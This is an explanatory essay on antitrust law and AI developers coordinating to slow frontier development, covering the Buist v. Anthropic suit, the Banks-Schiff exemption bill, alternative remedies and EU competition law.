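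*Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'* (Mark, 2026) reports that two Republican senators rejected the idea of an exemption on 15 September. On social media, President Trump dismissed the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy", according to Fortune.

The administration was more receptive to cooperation that didn't slow American companies down. In April it had promised to help them coordinate against distillation by Chinese competitors. By November, Amodei could cite a White House accord that recommended industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

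### *Buist v. Anthropic*

Four consumers who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in California on 18 September. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. They allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, making subscriptions less valuable. They want an injunction and treble damages, meaning three times the subscribers' losses.

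The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his competitors' replies as acceptance. They say the companies "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" their agreement. Stan reports that the complaint relies entirely on executives' public statements and press reports, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the companies' decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent.

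The complaint doesn't allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. That is sensible after *Professional Engineers*, because the plaintiffs gain little by disputing a motive that might not count as a defence even if it is sincere.

The weakest part of the case is the evidence of an agreement. The Supreme Court has required evidence of a conscious commitment to a common scheme, and a complaint must contain facts that point to an agreement rather than similar but independent behaviour. Welcoming an essay is not clearly such a commitment. On the public record, the companies had not settled how much to slow down, for how long or what would happen to a company that refused. Amodei's statement that some coordination would need government support suggests the companies had not yet agreed on that coordination.

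A public statement can still be unlawful, however. In 2006 the FTC took action against Valassis, a publisher of coupon inserts for newspapers, after its chief executive used an investor call to offer its main competitor an end to their price war. The FTC treated the remarks as an invitation to collude, although the competitor had not accepted. The FTC relied on its own statute, which doesn't require an agreement, and Valassis settled, so the case only partly helps the plaintiffs here.

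Lehane's remark may be the plaintiffs' best evidence, because it describes joint work that had gone on for weeks. If the work concerned test standards, it probably supports the companies. If it concerned release dates or the size of training runs, the public statements would look much more like the public part of an agreement. The plaintiffs can demand the internal records if the judge lets the case proceed.

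They would also have to prove a loss. Models have kept improving and prices have kept falling, so an economist would have to estimate how good a $20 subscription would have been without the alleged agreement. Suppose the answer is that 40 million subscribers each lost $1 a month for a year. The damages would be

40 million × $12 × 3 = $1.44 billion.

Under US antitrust law, each member of a conspiracy is liable for all the damages and can't make the others pay their share. A company with a 10 percent chance of losing such a case faces an expected cost of up to $144 million, plus years of legal fees. The benefit of a safer model goes largely to people outside the company, so a cautious lawyer will often advise against even a discussion that is probably legal.

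The case is at an early stage. Defendants in federal court usually have 60 days to respond if they waive formal service, and large companies often ask for more time and then move to dismiss. The court is unlikely to decide before 2027 whether the complaint describes an agreement.

### A lawsuit to stop development

On 12 November, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued the same four companies and Meta in San Francisco for the opposite reason. According to Claims Journal, they want the court to use California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models. They too rely on public statements by the companies' leaders, but mainly on warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

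In principle, both the consumers and the nonprofits could win their lawsuits. An injunction for the consumers would forbid the companies to agree on their pace of development, but it would not require any of them to move faster. A court order for the nonprofits would itself stop development, so the companies would not need an agreement with each other.

The nonprofits have a difficult case because they are asking a judge to halt an industry that Congress has chosen not to stop, mostly over harm that has not happened yet. A settlement in which the five companies jointly promised to slow down would bring back the antitrust problem, because consumers could challenge the promise as an agreement between competitors.

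### What one company can do alone

Anthropic's share-sale prospectus, published in October, suggested that the company would not slow down alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators but wanted every other form of pacing to apply to the whole industry. By his reading, Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to competitors if it didn't achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

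Even so, a month later Anthropic delayed pre-training by six weeks. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Section 1 does not forbid any of this if Anthropic decided alone. The *Buist* plaintiffs may argue that Anthropic was carrying out the alleged agreement, but they would need evidence that its competitors had promised something in return.

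The six-week delay will probably make little difference to the industry. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect can be this small because competitors keep working while one company waits. Suppose Anthropic would reach a dangerous capability in 20 weeks and OpenAI in 21. If only Anthropic waits six weeks, OpenAI gets there first, in week 21, so the world gains one week. If both wait, it gains six. Anthropic is also continuing its smaller research projects, which presumably reduces the effect further.

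The best argument for letting developers coordinate is that most of the benefit of a pause comes from companies pausing together, which is the conduct section 1 targets. It doesn't follow that the companies should choose the terms.

In November, Amodei turned to legislation, proposing requirements for risk assessment, testing, auditing, and embedded evaluators. He also proposed speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and rules to pace frontier development. He still considered stopping AI development altogether neither feasible nor desirable.

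### The Banks-Schiff exemption

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill for an antitrust exemption on 23 July, before the September dispute. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, justifies the bill by citing attacks in which Chinese companies distil American models. Developers notice these attacks first, but uncertainty about the law discourages them from planning a response together.

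The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) covers much more than distillation. The risks it lists include weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking, failures of critical infrastructure, loss of human control over AI, and AI that improves itself in a way that could cause one of these harms. It does not cover economic disruption, which Amodei also lists among the dangers of AI, so companies could not use the exemption to slow down to give workers time to find other jobs.

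The bill would protect two kinds of cooperation. Companies could exchange information and assistance about a covered risk, but not about prices or costs. They could also agree to delay or limit the training, testing, use or release of AI if they first gave the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the planned restriction.

A company relying on the exemption in court would have to prove that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with the risk. Other motives could account for no more than an "insubstantial part". The attorney general could still seek an injunction if the company failed to prove this, or if the agreement was likely to increase the covered risks overall, for example by letting a careless developer take the lead.

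The strongest evidence that companies need such a law concerns distillation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes testimony from Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, a safety group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He said that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and, because of antitrust concerns, had not discussed how to counter it. He also said that foreign developers had cut the American lead from 12–18 months to 4–6 months, partly through distillation.

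These statements come from supporters of the bill. Meserole represents the companies, and the article was written by people who work with the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors on the text. But the bill would also make it harder for companies to use the law as an excuse. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI, quoted by Senator Banks's office (2026), expects companies to "lose the excuse for staying silent".

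Five Republicans and four Democrats co-sponsor the bill in the House, according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026). *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators also tried a faster route earlier in 2026, securing a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill, which Congress nearly always passes. But no exemption had become law when the consumers sued in September, and the senators' public objections that week made one politically harder to pass.

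### The case against an exemption

Developers can profit from slowing down together even when their models are harmless. Suppose two leading developers each spend $4 billion on a new generation every six months, mainly to keep customers from switching to the other. If they agree to release one generation a year, each saves $4 billion a year without losing customers to the other, while customers pay the same prices for older models. Cartels that restrict research make money in this way, and a real safety problem would give the developers a respectable reason for their agreement.

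A court would find it hard to apply the "exclusive purpose" test, which is meant to exclude such agreements, because executives can sincerely believe that a model is dangerous and also welcome the $4 billion. Their emails will mention safety because their lawyers will know the test. The companies must prove their purpose, but only if someone sues them.

Customers may not find out that they have a reason to sue, because the bill requires the Justice Department to keep the companies' notices secret. The companies don't need the department's approval and don't have to wait after notifying it. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two market leaders, could notify the department on Monday and begin a six-month delay on Tuesday. The bill sets no maximum length for a delay.

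To get an injunction once the companies have proved their purpose, the attorney general has to show that the agreement makes the covered risks worse. Harm to customers or smaller developers doesn't count, even if it is large compared with the reduction in risk. The bill's explicit ban on boycotts and on dividing up markets applies to information exchanges but not to joint delays. A group of developers and cloud companies might therefore claim protection for jointly refusing to supply a newcomer they consider unsafe, though they would still have to prove that safety was their only real purpose.

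Critics also object to the companies making the decision themselves. Nick Rowley, the consumers' lead lawyer, fears the consequences if "private self-serving agreements" between the most powerful technology companies control AI safety, Fortune reports. His clients don't mind the companies asking Congress for regulation or even an exemption, but object to them acting without either. A public authority that ordered a slowdown would have to justify it to voters and courts, whereas a private group could time one for when its competitors were closest to catching up.

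Exemptions also tend to remain in force after the reason for them is gone. Congress largely exempted insurance companies from federal antitrust law in 1945 so that the states could regulate them. It withdrew the exemption for health insurers only in January 2021, after decades of criticism. An exemption for AI could last just as long, while the companies that benefit from it grow richer and better at defending it.

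Finally, some critics say the problem is exaggerated. Competitors can already share much safety information under the rule of reason, as Just Security acknowledges, and no antitrust agency or court has punished a laboratory for doing so. *Buist* weakens this argument because it shows that private plaintiffs will sue over public statements alone, but the lawsuit concerns the pace of development, not the sharing of safety information such as a warning about a hacker.

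These objections are much stronger against joint delays than against sharing information. A better bill would protect warnings and joint testing immediately, but require companies to get the Justice Department's approval before a joint delay, publish at least a summary of the agreement and renew it every few months. The Defense Production Act already works in a similar way. The president can sponsor agreements between companies for national defence, but the companies get an antitrust defence only after the attorney general finds that no option less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. The government used this process in 2020 to coordinate the supply of medical equipment.

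### Guidance, standards and legal limits

Congress could also amend an older law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The Act guarantees that courts judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to the actual loss if the companies have given notice of the project. But the Act excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead suggests allowing such restrictions for a limited time when companies discover a specific danger. Companies would still have to defend each pause under the rule of reason, so *Professional Engineers* would remain a problem unless Congress also told judges to count safety as a benefit.

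Agency guidance would be quicker, because it needs no vote in Congress. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, over the dissent of Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC. The agencies have since asked for comments on a replacement. Several groups want it to cover AI safety, including the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank. New guidelines could reassure companies about joint testing and incident reports, but they wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, so they would not have prevented *Buist*.

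The agencies took this route with cybersecurity in April 2014, when they stated that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about attacks. Companies remained uncertain, and in December 2015 Congress passed an exemption. Just Security presents this as the model for AI. The comparison works well for information about threats, but the 2015 law protects sharing information and assistance, which doesn't delay products as an agreement to slow development would.

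Developers can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter stating whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. This suits a pause better than general guidance because officials can examine the actual terms. Private plaintiffs can still sue. The procedure often takes months but need not. During the pandemic in 2020, the agencies promised to answer urgent requests within seven days of receiving the necessary information.

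A standards body could write common tests and let each developer decide what to do with the results. It would have to include more than the market leaders. The Frontier Model Forum's members don't include SpaceXAI or any start-ups, so its standards could easily favor the companies that wrote them. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring had recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic pipes, and the proposal lost by four votes. The Supreme Court refused to shield them from antitrust liability. A body with independent experts and public votes would be harder for a group of companies to control, but if its members agreed not to release any model that failed its tests, it would become another version of the shared auditor.

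| Remedy | Protection from private lawsuits | Could it cover a joint slowdown? |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption on the Banks-Schiff model | yes, if companies prove their purpose | yes |
| Agency guidance | no | unlikely |
| Business review letter | no | yes, one plan at a time |
| Standards body | little | no, only common tests |
| Binding legal limit | yes | yes, including companies that would refuse to join |

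A binding legal limit removes the antitrust problem and also covers developers that would refuse to join a voluntary pause. The Secretary of Commerce's emergency power in the FRONTIER Act and Amodei's speed limits would both be examples. Felstead considers legislation the best solution but the least likely in the near term. Companies can lobby for it together in the meantime, because the Supreme Court has long protected joint requests to the government from antitrust liability.

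### A joint slowdown under EU law

EU competition law is initially just as strict about such an agreement, but gives the companies a better chance to justify it. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". A pact to train smaller models or release them later would fit that description closely.

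The European Commission has punished an agreement about technical progress before. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel emissions better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it revealed the cartel. AI developers would say they are slowing a technology that endangers the public, whereas the carmakers slowed one that would have protected it. This difference matters mostly at the next stage, when the companies try to justify their agreement.

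Article 101(3) allows a restrictive agreement that meets four conditions. The agreement must improve production or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, contain only indispensable restrictions and leave substantial competition in the market. In 1999 the Commission used this rule to approve an agreement among washing machine makers to stop producing and importing the least efficient models. It counted the environmental benefit, which it estimated at more than seven times the extra cost to buyers. An American court following *Professional Engineers* would have struggled to count that benefit.

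Developers could make a similar calculation for a pause, but they would need better evidence. Unlike a washing machine's electricity use, the amount by which three months of research reduces the chance of a catastrophe cannot be measured. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines, the people who benefit should also be largely the same as the customers harmed by the agreement. This requirement may be less of an obstacle for AI, since a major cyberattack would also hurt most people who use chatbots.

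The companies would probably find the third condition hardest to meet. The Commission can already restrict a dangerous model under the AI Act, so it could argue that a private agreement is not indispensable. A narrow pause on one type of model after a failed test, with a fixed end date, would have a much better chance than a general promise to slow down. Joint research would be easier still to justify because, as Felstead notes, the EU regards it as most likely to bring progress when the partners contribute complementary skills or assets.

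American developers would have to satisfy both US and EU antitrust law, because a pause agreed in California would also delay products in Europe. An exemption from Congress would not bind the European Commission, which can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover. A US law that required the delay would be safer for the companies than one that permitted it, because they could then tell the Commission that they had not made an agreement with each other.
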